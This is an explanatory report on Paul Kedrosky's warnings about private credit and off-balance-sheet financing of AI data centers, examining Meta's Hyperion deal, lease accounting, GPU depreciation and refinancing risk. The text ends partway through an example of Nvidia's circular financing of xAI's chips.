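# Paul Kedrosky's warnings about private credit and off-balance-sheet financing of AI data centers

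## What did Paul Kedrosky warn about in 2025?

Paul Kedrosky, an investor who writes about technology and finance, is a partner at the venture firm SK Ventures and a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's initiative on the digital economy. Around 2008 he wrote about subprime securitization, the bundling of risky American home loans into bonds, which helped set off that year's financial crisis. In 2025 he turned to the data centers that technology companies were building to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Through the summer he wrote mostly about the scale of construction, which he thought was large enough to distort US economic statistics. By the autumn he was talking mostly about debt. Rich companies had begun the boom with their own money, but in his account it had since become a credit boom, with much of the borrowing where ordinary investors would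 not see it.

### Why companies with so much cash borrow

The biggest builders and operators of data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips is called capital expenditure, or capex. Kedrosky told the journalist Derek Thompson (2025), in *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop*, that about 60 percent of the cost of a data center goes on GPUs, the specialized chips that run most AI models. Asia Times (2025) reported in August that seven leading American technology firms spent $102.5 billion on capex in their latest quarters, and that capex was more than a third of sales at Microsoft and Meta.

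Kedrosky attributed the borrowing to limited cash. Capital spending was already absorbing about half of the hyperscalers' free cash flow (roughly, the cash a business generates beyond what it needs to keep running), and shareholders resist spending more of it. Private AI labs such as OpenAI do not have that kind of cash. Meta's share price reflected shareholder resistance. On October 29, 2025, the company reported record revenue, Mark Zuckerberg promised to raise AI spending "aggressively", and the shares fell 11 percent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Yet More AI Bubble Worries, Now on Debt Side* (2025).

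In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion of data-center spending through 2028. It expected the hyperscalers to cover about half of it from their own cash flow, which left about $1.5 trillion for outsiders to supply. Corporate bonds would provide $200 billion of that and securities backed by data centers another $150 billion, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. According to Compute Law Blog, the forecast for private credit was about $800 billion. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a digest of an economics webinar, compares the total of these three, $1.15 trillion, with the $2 trillion of subprime mortgage securitizations in 2007. The comparison is loose because it matches several years of expected lending against money already lent. Morgan Stanley was also among the banks competing to arrange these deals, so it had a commercial interest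 in a large financing gap.

Private credit means loans that investment funds make in place of banks and that do not trade on public markets. Axios' *How growing credit risk could pop the AI bubble* recounts that it grew after the 2008 crisis, when banks pulled back from lending and the funds took over. The funds have a lot of money and like projects that absorb large amounts at once. Slides from Columbia Business School put the private credit already in data centers at $200 billion to $250 billion. Morgan Stanley forecast three to four times that amount.

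Often the borrower is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow against it. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the usual steps. A group of sponsors puts equity into the vehicle. The vehicle sells debt privately to credit funds and other institutions, and uses the money to buy or build the data center. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may add guarantees, and its rent pays the lenders. The hyperscaler therefore pays rent over many years instead of a huge sum upfront. Most of the debt is off-balance-sheet, meaning that it funds the company's project but does not appear among the company's own debts. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is the best-known case.

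The BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing" because the obligation works much like a debt, regardless of how it is accounted for. They also report that the hyperscalers still borrowed mainly through ordinary corporate bonds, which are publicly disclosed and came to more than $100 billion in 2025, a point that Kedrosky's emphasis can obscure.

In a June 2025 overview of how these deals work, Kedrosky put the premium for borrowing through a vehicle at 200 to 300 basis points, Naked Capitalism reported. That is 2 to 3 percentage points of interest, or $200 million to $300 million a year on every $10 billion borrowed. Part of the premium is the usual price of private credit. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, an overview by the law firm White & Case, says that private credit usually costs 150 to 200 basis points more than a bank's construction loan. Meta could have avoided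 both premiums by selling bonds in its own name. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says that such companies use vehicles to report less debt and protect their credit ratings.

### How large was the boom?

In July, Kedrosky published "Honey, AI Capex is Eating the Economy", the essay that made his argument widely known. He relayed an analyst's guess, based on the data-center sales of the chip designer Nvidia, that capital spending on AI might reach about 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, "given a standard multiplier". In the extract that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted, Kedrosky added that AI spending's share of GDP was probably about a fifth of the railroads' share at its peak, and still rising quickly.

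The 2 percent figure includes a multiplier, which adds the wages and orders that the spending sets off elsewhere, so direct spending was smaller. In December, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, in *Is Your AI Funded by Junk Bonds?*, put AI capex at about 1.6 percent of GDP for the year, with Goldman Sachs estimates pointing above 3 percent for 2026. The July guess was therefore roughly right for 2025, though spending was expected to pass it the next year. The railroad fraction depends heavily on which measure of railroad spending is used. Railroad building averaged 2 percent of GDP a year during the 1850s, according to a passage quoted in NextDraft's *The Elephant in the Boom*, so AI spending in 2025 was already close to that decade's average.

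Kedrosky was mainly interested in how long the railroads last. "These are not railroads", he wrote, because the money was going into equipment that loses its value fast.

A month later, Kedrosky (2025) returned to the subject in *Honey, AI Capex Keeps Eating… Everything*, prompted by strange growth figures. Tariffs had made imports collapse and exports rise, high interest rates had held down real estate, and spending on information technology had jumped. He focused on the technology spending rather than the tariffs. By then he had concluded that AI data centers were taking a larger share of GDP than telecom networks did at the height of the dot-com boom, and that they worked as a private stimulus program, making up for flat consumption, weak hiring and a decline in housebuilding.

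In a September podcast, which Thompson published as a transcript on October 2, Kedrosky said that data-center spending "probably accounted for half of GDP growth" in the first half of 2025. On December 3, in *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*, he told the economist Paul Krugman (2025) that the share was more than half, and that without this spending the country would arguably have been in recession.

The official accounts have no separate line for AI spending. Krugman complained that the usual proxy, information equipment plus software, includes plenty that has nothing to do with AI and leaves out the buildings. Kedrosky therefore added up what the companies said they were spending. He conceded to Krugman that they like to announce giant figures, partly to scare off competitors. Company totals also include data centers abroad, which add nothing to American output. The totals varied a good deal.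 In December, Kedrosky spoke of an annual rate above $1 trillion, while Thompson had cited a projection of about $400 billion for 2025.

A more basic objection is that Kedrosky's headline number does not visibly adjust for imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a GPU made in Taiwan, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, leaving GDP unchanged. By Kedrosky's own figures, equipment makes up 60 to 70 percent of the cost of a data center. If all of it were imported, each dollar of data-center spending would add only 30 to 40 cents to GDP, and a contribution of half of all growth would shrink to between 15 and 20 percent. That range is a low estimate, because some of the equipment is American. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, doubted in a briefing that AI capex was carrying the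 economy at all. He thought rising share prices had so far done more to support demand by making households feel richer and spend more.

There is also a tension with another part of Kedrosky's case. He told Thompson that data centers were drawing capital away from everyone else, as telecom had in the 1990s. A private equity firm with hundreds of billions to invest would rather write thirty enormous checks than thousands of small ones, so a small manufacturer hoping to gain from tariffs finds that financing is more expensive or unavailable. This is plausible, but if it is true, some of the money in data centers would otherwise have paid for factories. Subtracting AI spending from today's economy would then overstate how much growth the boom added, and the overstatement would be larger the more capital AI displaced.

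A safer claim is that AI investment was a large and unusually concentrated part of American growth in early 2025. Kedrosky later gave higher figures. In March 2026 he told Thompson (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, that AI investment accounted for 50 to 80 percent of growth, depending on the quarter and whose figures one used.

### Four ingredients

In October Kedrosky shifted his warning from the amount of money to its source. He told Axios that it was "increasingly not the case" that the technology giants could pay for AI from free cash flow, as optimists held. Because so much of the debt sat in SPVs, it was hard to tell whether the technology company, the lender or the investors in the lender's funds would bear a loss. Ruth Yang, head of private markets analytics at the rating agency S&P Global, was calmer. She told the same reporter that the private lenders she spoke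 to had thought hard about these deals and treated each one almost as a project to finance on its own merits. She said this was how capital markets innovate when it is done correctly, though she saw a risk of overbuilding. She and Kedrosky disagreed about how carefully the lenders were choosing, and in 2025 hardly any of the loans were old enough to show who was right. Bivens also saw little evidence of financial fragility so far.

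Kedrosky gave the broadest form of his thesis in November on the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots*, where he said this boom was the first to combine every major ingredient of past bubbles. The Felder Report's *A Frankenstein of Financial Bubbles* (2025) cited the remark. A few weeks later, he told Krugman that the ingredients were real estate, technology, loose credit and government. The housing bubble of the 2000s had been about property and credit, and the telecom bubble about technology with some credit. Data centers are buildings with tenants, full of new technology, and lenders were eager to finance them. The government element came from the argument that the United States must beat China, whatever it takes. Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government loan guarantee. David Sacks,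 President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, a remark he later qualified.

Kedrosky described to Krugman what he called a flywheel in credit. Financiers had found a repeatable structure in which an outside investor puts capital into an SPV, a technology company contributes the technology, and the SPV issues securities with an attractive yield. Buyers of those securities rely on the credit of Meta or Google and stop asking what happens in the data center. Some contracts require a tenant who leaves early to pay the present value of the remaining rent. Certain lenders had said openly that they would not mind an early exit, since they would get their money back sooner and could lend it again. Kedrosky thought this gave them an incentive to make bad loans, though arguably such loans are bad for the lender only if the tenant cannot pay.

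He called the result a rational bubble, by which he meant something close to a coordination failure. Each participant's decision is defensible on its own, but nobody is responsible for asking how many data centers the country needs in total. The property lender knows little about AI but can recognize a good tenant. The technology company builds ahead of demand because it expects only two or three firms to survive and intends to be one of them. Local officials offer tax breaks because they want the investment. Economists usually use "rational bubble" for a price that stays above an asset's worth because each buyer expects to sell to another at a higher price.

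The AI data center boom is probably not the first of its kind. In the 1860s, Congress gave the transcontinental railroads land and lent them government bonds, and the companies sold their own bonds to private investors, so the railroad boom matches all four ingredients fairly well. Kedrosky himself cited the railroads in the March 2026 interview, telling Thompson that about half of the track laid at the peak of building was eventually abandoned and that a series of financial crashes followed. His argument is only slightly weaker if the AI boom isn't the first of its kind, because overbuilding needs only the coordination problem and easy credit.

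In the same interview, Kedrosky said that "AI is an incredibly important technology" and that calling the infrastructure a bubble is different from saying the models don't work. Railroads were also a good idea, and by 1900 they made up about 62 percent of the American stock market. He objected to how much people were building and whose money they were using.

Kedrosky sometimes combined his warning about debt with a forecast about technology. He told Krugman that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were near an architectural dead end and that their progress outside software had slowed sharply. He could be wrong about this and still be right about the debt, but the two are connected because AI companies need sales to pay rent. Thompson, who had agreed in 2025 that AI was a bubble, changed his mind early in 2026 when sales of new AI agents began to rise as steeply as the spending.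 He called Kedrosky, who still held his view, and asked to be persuaded again.

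## How did Meta's Hyperion deal keep $27 billion of debt off its balance sheet?

Hyperion is a data-center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, in rural northeast Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta transferred 80 percent of the project to investors, agreed to rent the campus from them, and promised to cover losses if the buildings later fell too far in value. A separate company borrowed $27.3 billion on the basis of those commitments, and none of that borrowing appears among Meta's own debts.

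### Who owns the campus, and who borrowed the money

On October 21, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm. The funds own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent, and each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs. The listed costs cover buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not GPUs.

Meta had already started work, so it contributed land and unfinished construction to the venture. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion of cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion, presumably to bring the two sides' contributions into line with their shares. Meta gave that reason for a similar payment in a later deal.

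Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its money through a special purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor. The vehicle issued $27.3 billion of notes due in 2049, and Blue Owl added only $2.45 billion of equity, according to highyieldharry in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*. The asset manager PIMCO led the purchase of the notes. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Goldman (2025) in the Fortune article *Meta’s $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street’s hottest new*. S&P, the only agency to rate the notes, gave them an A+, one step below Meta's own rating. The notes yielded 6.58 percent.

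Accounts differ on whether Beignet Investor, the borrower, is the joint venture itself or an entity on Blue Owl's side of it. Goldman wrote that the joint venture issued the bonds, and TipRanks' *A Behind-the-Scenes Look at How Meta Raised $30 Billion* says Blue Owl owns 80 percent of Beignet Investor, which would make Meta a part-owner of the borrower. But Meta's announcement described the debt as funding part of the capital that Blue Owl was raising, which suggests that Beignet Investor is on Blue Owl's side. If so, Beignet Investor combines the borrowed money with Blue Owl's equity to pay for the 80 percent stake in the venture. According to findvalue23 in *Study*, a project company called Laidley owns the campus itself.

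The notes raised more than Blue Owl's share of about $21.6 billion in building costs. Much of the difference probably goes toward interest, because the notes cost about $1.8 billion a year at 6.58 percent and Meta's rent does not begin until 2029.

### A short lease and a long guarantee

Meta's leases run for four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. If Meta renews every time, it will pay rent until 2049, when the notes fall due. It has committed only to the first four years, for about $12.31 billion in rent, according to its quarterly report for early 2026. That is less than half of what Beignet Investor borrowed, so the lenders need Meta to renew or someone else to pay.

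To persuade them, Meta gave a residual value guarantee, which is a tenant's promise to pay the difference, up to a cap, if a building is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. In a hypothetical case, the guaranteed value is $20 billion. If the campus would sell for $12 billion when Meta leaves, Meta pays the $8 billion shortfall, up to the cap. If the campus would sell for $21 billion, Meta pays nothing.

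Meta's Hyperion guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. The guaranteed values start at about $28 billion in total, slightly more than the entire note issue, and decline over time. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions hold, the most it can owe is the gap between a property's market value and its guaranteed value. Before Meta disclosed the $28 billion figure, MBI Deep Dives guessed in *The coming debt deluge?* that the maximum was about $23 billion.

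MBI Deep Dives compares the arrangement to a synthetic lease, an older device in which the tenant signs a short lease but bears most of the financial risk of owning the building. Meta also took on construction risk. According to findvalue23, it must pay full rent even if the campus opens late, in exchange for credits it recovers gradually, and it covers any costs beyond 105 percent of the budget.

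### Why the accounts show so little

US accounting rules require a company to consolidate a vehicle like this one, or report the vehicle's assets and debts as its own, if the company both has a large enough stake in the outcome and controls the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic performance. Meta is managing construction, will manage the property and will be the tenant, but it concluded that the most important decisions were about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings. Meta does not control those decisions, so it does not consolidate the venture.

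Treating the decisions that follow Meta's departure as the most important ones is defensible, because the rent is largely settled in advance while the resale value is not. But it was a close call, and the result is somewhat odd, since Meta is the reason the campus exists. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounts and listed the question as a critical audit matter, a label for areas that require difficult judgment. EY called the audit of this decision "especially challenging", according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a capital-markets magazine. The columnist argued that other companies could not rely on copying the deal, since another auditor might decide differently.

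Two further rules keep the lease renewals and the guarantee off the balance sheet. *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them, citing a report by the rating agency Moody's. A company counts the rent for a renewal period only if renewal is "reasonably certain", which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70 percent. It records a guarantee like Meta's only if it will probably have to pay. Moody's pointed out that a company that thinks it will probably renew, but isn't reasonably certain, can therefore leave out both the later rent and the guarantee, although it will have to pay one or the other unless the building holds its value.

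In its 2025 accounts, Meta valued its stake in the venture at $1.83 billion and put its maximum exposure to loss at $45.95 billion. The larger figure includes the stake, the first four years of rent, the full $28 billion guarantee and Meta's remaining construction payments, which are about $3.8 billion by subtraction. The value of the stake therefore reflects very little of what Meta has promised. Not all of this is hidden debt, because the rent pays for buildings that Meta intends to use, and Meta would owe the full guarantee only if the campus became worthless before the guaranteed values had declined.

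### What did Meta pay for this?

Each extra percentage point of interest on $27.3 billion costs about $273 million a year. Kedrosky's premium of 200 to 300 basis points would have cost $546 million to $819 million a year.

The actual premium was about half the low end of Kedrosky's range. Findvalue23 compares Hyperion's 6.58 percent yield with 5.44 percent on Meta's own bonds due in 2053, a gap of 114 basis points, or about $311 million a year. Meta also sold $30 billion of new bonds in its own name that autumn. None of them paid more than 5.75 percent, although some run until 2065, according to InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*, a machine-made digest of the annual report. Hyperion's yield was 83 basis points above that rate. Before the sale, AllMind's *Meta closes record $30 billion deal to fund giant Louisiana data centre* gave a figure of 225 basis points, but that was the expected gap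 over US government bonds.

Kedrosky gave his range in June, before the deal had a price, and was describing such financings in general. Weaker borrowers do pay much more. Findvalue23 reports yields of about 12.5 percent on debt for a vehicle that buys GPUs and leases them to Elon Musk's xAI.

Meta could easily afford the extra interest, since it earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Those earnings make the choice harder to explain, and the IFR columnist saw no sign that Meta had enough debt to need aggressive accounting. MBI Deep Dives offers a better reason than making the balance sheet look stronger. A data center lasts 20 to 30 years, and Meta cannot know which design it will want in ten, so an option to leave has some value. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, also emphasized flexibility, though the guarantee means that leaving could be expensive.

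### Do lenders ignore the data center?

Kedrosky's first criticism was that investors disregard the vehicle and focus on Meta, and that this drives the cycle of lending and building he described to Krugman. In his view, they treat the notes almost as a synthetic security that behaves like Meta's debt but pays more.

The evidence from Hyperion mostly supports the claim about investors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported in September that Meta's guarantee had been decisive in a bidding war among lenders. Investors soon priced the notes almost like Meta's own debt. When trading began, the price rose from 100 to about 110, a paper gain of some $2.7 billion for the buyers. Because the notes repay their principal in 2049, that rise would have lowered their yield by about 0.8 percentage points, leaving it only about a third of a point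 above the yield on Meta's 2053 bonds.

This was reasonable of the noteholders, given the size of the guarantee. The guarantee also weakens the comparison with subprime lending, where the firms that made the loans often sold them and passed on the risk. Meta decides whether to build and bears much of the loss if the campus turns out to be useless, so it is thinking about what happens inside the data center even if the noteholders are not. Kedrosky's worry applies more where the company behind the lease is weaker or has guaranteed less.

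Naked Capitalism also questions whether such risks ever leave the sponsor. Before 2008, banks moved credit card loans into supposedly separate vehicles. When losses rose, investors pressed the banks to absorb some of them, and the banks agreed because they needed those investors to keep buying. A technology company that depends on repeated deals could face the same pressure, whatever its contracts require.

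Securitization has increased. *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, put securities backed by data-center leases at $40 billion, up from $1.3 billion in 2022. Meta also repeated the Hyperion structure almost exactly. In July 2026 it announced a venture for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock's funds owning 80 percent (Meta, 2026). The deal involved $12.5 billion of debt, four-year leases and a guarantee starting at about $13 billion.

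Other companies have backed data centers that they don't rent themselves. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent, was guaranteeing $48.0 billion of other firms' data-center rent, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Lenders in those deals rely on Google to pay if the tenant can't.

But investors later demanded higher yields. They wanted more than 7 percent on the El Paso debt, Capacity reported, although its structure was nearly identical to Hyperion's. Changes in general interest rates may explain some of the increase. Even so, higher borrowing costs usually limit overbuilding, and Kedrosky's account of the cycle makes little allowance for that.

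### Do lenders gain when a tenant leaves?

His other criticism concerned exit payments set at the present value of a departing tenant's remaining rent. A lender could profit from such a payment if it can lend the money again at a rate above the one the contract uses to discount the rent. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a tenant owes $1 billion a year for ten more years and the contract discounts those payments at 5 percent. The tenant can leave by paying about $7.7 billion at once. If the lender can lend that money again at 7 percent, it will collect about $1.1 billion a year for ten years instead of $1 billion. At 4 percent, it would collect about $950 million a year.

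A lender with such a contract should therefore be glad to see the tenant leave when new loans pay well, and it has less reason to ask whether the tenant will want the building for long. Kedrosky described this perverse incentive. It depends on the tenant having the cash to pay and the lender finding another sound borrower. Both are less likely in a slump, when tenants have the most reason to leave.

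Hyperion's guarantee differs because Meta's payment depends on the campus's market value, not on all the future rent. If the campus is worth more than the guaranteed value, Meta owes nothing. In the earlier example, Meta pays $8 billion and the venture has to raise the other $12 billion by selling the campus or finding a new tenant. If a buyer then offers only $10 billion, the investors are $2 billion short. Noteholders who bought at 110 would also lose money if an exit led to early repayment at 100.

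Hyperion's lenders therefore have good reason to want Meta to stay. Kedrosky's criticism is a poor description of Hyperion, the best-known of these deals, but it may be fair to others. He attributed the remark about welcoming exits to some private credit firms and did not say that it described Hyperion.

### Old tools, larger sums

The vehicles are conventional. White & Case traces the practice of layering a joint venture over a project company to infrastructure projects in other capital-intensive industries, and findvalue23 notes that American cities have used pass-through borrowers for decades. This history fits the calmer view that Ruth Yang of S&P gave Axios. Her account and Kedrosky's may both be true, since a lender can examine a contract carefully and conclude that Meta's guarantee is what matters. S&P had rated the Hyperion notes, so its staff were not disinterested observers.

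Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, made a different defense in City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*. He said that off-balance-sheet deals looked modest beside the operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which he expected to approach $700 billion in 2026. But he also expected the four to spend more than $600 billion on capex that year, which would use most of that cash.

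In December 2025 the Financial Times counted more than $120 billion that Meta, xAI, Oracle and the data-center operator CoreWeave had raised through special purpose vehicles. Fudzilla's *Big Tech hiding AI debt* (2025) specifies that this total includes both debt and equity.

In July 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the off-balance-sheet obligations of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $1.65 trillion, but this total measured something different from Hyperion's $27 billion of debt. The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* called these obligations debt and compared them to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after using separate entities to hide what it owed. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, rebuilt the total from the companies' public filings. About half was rent on leases that had not started, and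 the other half was commitments to buy equipment, services and construction. The companies had disclosed all of these obligations, and none was money they had already borrowed.

| Obligation | Amount | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and equity raised through vehicles (Meta, xAI, Oracle, CoreWeave) | More than $120 billion | December 2025 | Fudzilla |
| The five companies' own borrowings | $430 billion | July 2026 | Leung |
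| The five companies' purchase and construction commitments | $829 billion | July 2026 | Leung |
| The five companies' leases not yet started | $831 billion | August 2026 | 虎嗅网 |

Adding these rows together would count some obligations twice, because the rent on a lease often repays a vehicle's debt. The lease figure is the closest to what Kedrosky was describing. Moody's put it at $662 billion at the end of 2025, and *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) put it at about $1.3 trillion by November 2026. These leases will go on the companies' balance sheets as the buildings open. David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, said the companies had not avoided a liability through clever structuring, since they had yet to receive what they would be paying for. A count of lease commitments can still omit large obligations. For Hyperion, it would include only the first four years of rent, $12.31 billion,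 and exclude the $28 billion guarantee.

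## Can the data centers repay their debt before the chips lose their value?

Kedrosky expected trouble mainly because of a maturity mismatch, in which debt lasts longer than the asset that generates the money to repay it. GPUs make up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's cost, and in 2025 he argued that they may last only about two years when companies train models on them. Some of the loans run for 30 years, so an owner would have to buy new chips many times before clearing the debt. Kedrosky expected a wave of refinancing in 2028.

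Technology companies reply that the building, the power supply and the cooling keep their value, so the owner can install new chips. Kedrosky told Krugman that this assumes the problem away. Even someone who got the empty building for free would have to pay most of the cost of a working data center.

### How long do the chips last?

Training runs a chip at full power day and night, which Kedrosky compared to entering a car in 24-hour races. He said chips last about 2.5 years on average, and that heat usually destroys them before better models replace them. He also said a data center with 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs should see one fail every three or four hours.

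These figures are inconsistent. If chips last 2.5 years (21,900 hours) on average and fail at a steady rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would have a failure about every 2.2 hours, and one with 20,000 chips would have one about every 1.1 hours. A failure every three to four hours implies an average life of at least 3.4 years with 10,000 chips, and up to about nine years with 20,000.

Kedrosky did not name his source to Krugman, but the three-hour figure closely matches Meta's experience training Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a job that used 16,384 GPUs. That is one interruption every three hours, as *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out.

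However, a job can be interrupted without any chip dying, because its GPUs work in step and a fault in a single machine or network link can stop all of them. Meta attributed 58.7 percent of the interruptions, or about 246, to GPU problems, and software restarted the job in nearly every case. If the chips had a mean life of 2.5 years, about 970 of them would have died in those 54 days. Even if each of the 246 GPU problems had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing only about 10 percent of its GPUs a year.

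Newer figures show an even lower failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU memory and processors caused about 30 percent of them. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, that is a fault in roughly 3 percent of GPUs a year, compared with about 8 percent for similar faults in the Llama 3 job. Neither source shows how chips hold up in their fourth or fifth year, when wear could be worse. The newer data does support Kedrosky's remark that failing chips can be hard to find. Engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days.

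Obsolescence is probably the bigger threat. *The GPU Debt Treadmill*, by the newsletter writer Friedman, cites estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 15 to 30 times as efficient as the previous generation at running models. An old chip may therefore cost too much to run even if it still works perfectly.

Companies and investors disagree about how fast the chips lose value. CoreWeave depreciates its GPUs over six years and its rival Nebius over four, while the investors Michael Burry and Jim Chanos estimate an economic life of two to three years, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an analysis on a venture capital firm's website. The rate also depends on how customers use the chips. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes monitoring data in which the depreciation of identical GPUs varied by 30 to 45 percent between customers.

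Market prices are inconclusive. Data Gravity reports that the hourly rental price of a GPU fell from about $8 in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to about $2.35 by March 2026. The fall shows how quickly a chip's earnings can shrink, but the recovery is hard to reconcile with claims that chips are worthless after two years. Data Gravity also cites estimates that a two- or three-year-old cluster sells for 50 to 70 percent of its original price if it is still running when the buyer takes over, and suggests perhaps 30 to 50 percent if the seller has to dismantle it in a hurry. Very few sales back up these numbers. The broadest public record of used-GPU sales covers 10,911 units over three years, worth $26.3 million in total.

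### Why the length of the loan matters

A hypothetical data center costs $10 billion, with $6.5 billion spent on chips and $3.5 billion on the shell, meaning the building, power and cooling. The owner borrows $7 billion at 6.5 percent and repays it in equal annual installments.

| | 20-year loan | 5-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | $0.64 billion | $1.68 billion |
| Still owed after three years | $6.4 billion | $3.1 billion |
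| Debt left if the shell sells for its cost | $2.9 billion | None |

If the chips are worthless after three years, the 20-year lender is in serious trouble. The used chips would have to sell for about 45 percent of their original cost to cover the remaining $2.9 billion of debt. Selling the running cluster would probably raise that much, by Data Gravity's estimates, but selling dismantled servers might not.

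The shorter loan moves much of the risk from the lender to the owner. The five-year lender is safe even if the chips are worthless, as long as the shell holds its value. But the owner needs more than two and a half times as much cash each year, and then another $6.5 billion for new chips.

### Which loans do the real deals resemble?

The mismatch Kedrosky warns about would be most dangerous where lenders finance chips with 20-year debt, but the best-known deals don't do that. Hyperion's long-term notes pay for buildings and power, not GPUs. Old chips could hurt the noteholders only indirectly, if Meta decided that the campus wasn't worth refitting and left. But the finance professor Karl Schmedders cites an estimate that the project will have only $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on the debt (*AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, 2026).

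Loans against GPUs are much shorter. Most go to neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy GPUs and rent them out. CoreWeave's first big loan, $2.3 billion in August 2023, became the model for later ones. The borrower was a special purpose vehicle that held the chips and the take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for capacity whether or not they use it. The payments were meant to repay the loan before the chips became obsolete, so that the lenders would never have to sell used GPUs.

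Neil Tiwari of Magnetar, one of the lenders behind that first deal, argues that this makes the chips' future value irrelevant to the lender. Friedman, who reports the argument, accepts it for individual loans.

Loan prices suggest that lenders care more about customers' credit than about the chips' resale value. In March 2026, CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against a contract with one customer that had a strong credit rating. It paid 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate. Seven weeks later, it borrowed $3.1 billion against contracts with two customers with weaker credit and paid 4.5 points above SOFR, according to Friedman's *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*. The second loan cost more even though it had a guarantee from CoreWeave that the first lacked. The chips were broadly similar, so the customers' credit probably explains most of the gap. Data Gravity searched a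 later CoreWeave loan agreement and found no mention of an appraisal, a resale value or a loan-to-value ratio.

The protection weakens when a contract ends before the loan does. Schmedders reports that one CoreWeave loan lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. The five-year loan in the example still has $3.1 billion outstanding with two years left. If the customer leaves then, the lender depends on finding another customer or selling the chips. A neocloud that rents its buildings can't sell them to repay the loan.

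Friedman worries more about the owner. A neocloud has to keep borrowing for each new generation of chips to stay competitive, and it can run into trouble even while every existing loan performs as planned. This is close to Kedrosky's concern, except that the pressure falls first on the company's shareholders.

Anthropic's financing has a different mismatch. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Some of the chips will go into buildings at Lake Mariner, where the first lease runs for ten years. After the first chip lease ends, the buildings' lenders will therefore depend on continued demand for the space or on Google, which has partly guaranteed the rent.

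### Is there a refinancing wave in 2028?

Developers have often financed a data center with a short-term loan for construction and the first years of operation, then refinanced with a long-term one. A three-year loan signed in 2025 comes due in 2028, so Kedrosky's date is reasonable for deals of that type.

Advait Arun, a finance researcher at the Center for Public Enterprise, shared this worry in 2025 but has since partly changed his mind. In PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026), he said that deals such as Hyperion had delayed the problem for the largest companies because a single long-term debt covers both construction and operation. He still saw refinancing risk among neoclouds. They may face it before 2028, since the contracts that CoreWeave and others signed in 2023 and 2024 begin to expire in 2027.

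Borrowers who do have to refinance may pay higher interest rates. Yields on the highest-rated data-center bonds rose from below 5 percent at the start of 2026 to nearly 7 percent in November, according to *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026). Two extra percentage points on the $6.4 billion left on the long loan in the example would cost $128 million a year.

### How Nvidia helps pay for its own chips

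A contract's value depends on whether the customer can pay, and some customers get money from their suppliers. In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or supports its credit, and the customer then buys the supplier's products.

The vehicle that buys GPUs for xAI is a clear case. It set out to raise about $20 billion, and Nvidia agreed to contribute up to $2 billion of that as equity. If the vehicle raises the full sum and spends it all on Nvidia's GPUs, the money moves as follows:

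1. Nvidia puts in $2 billion, and lenders and other investors put in $18 billion.
2. The vehicle pays Nvidia $20 billion for GPUs, which Nvidia records as sales.
3. xAI rents the GPUs from the vehicle.
4. The rent repays the lenders, and the owners, including Nvidia, keep what is left.

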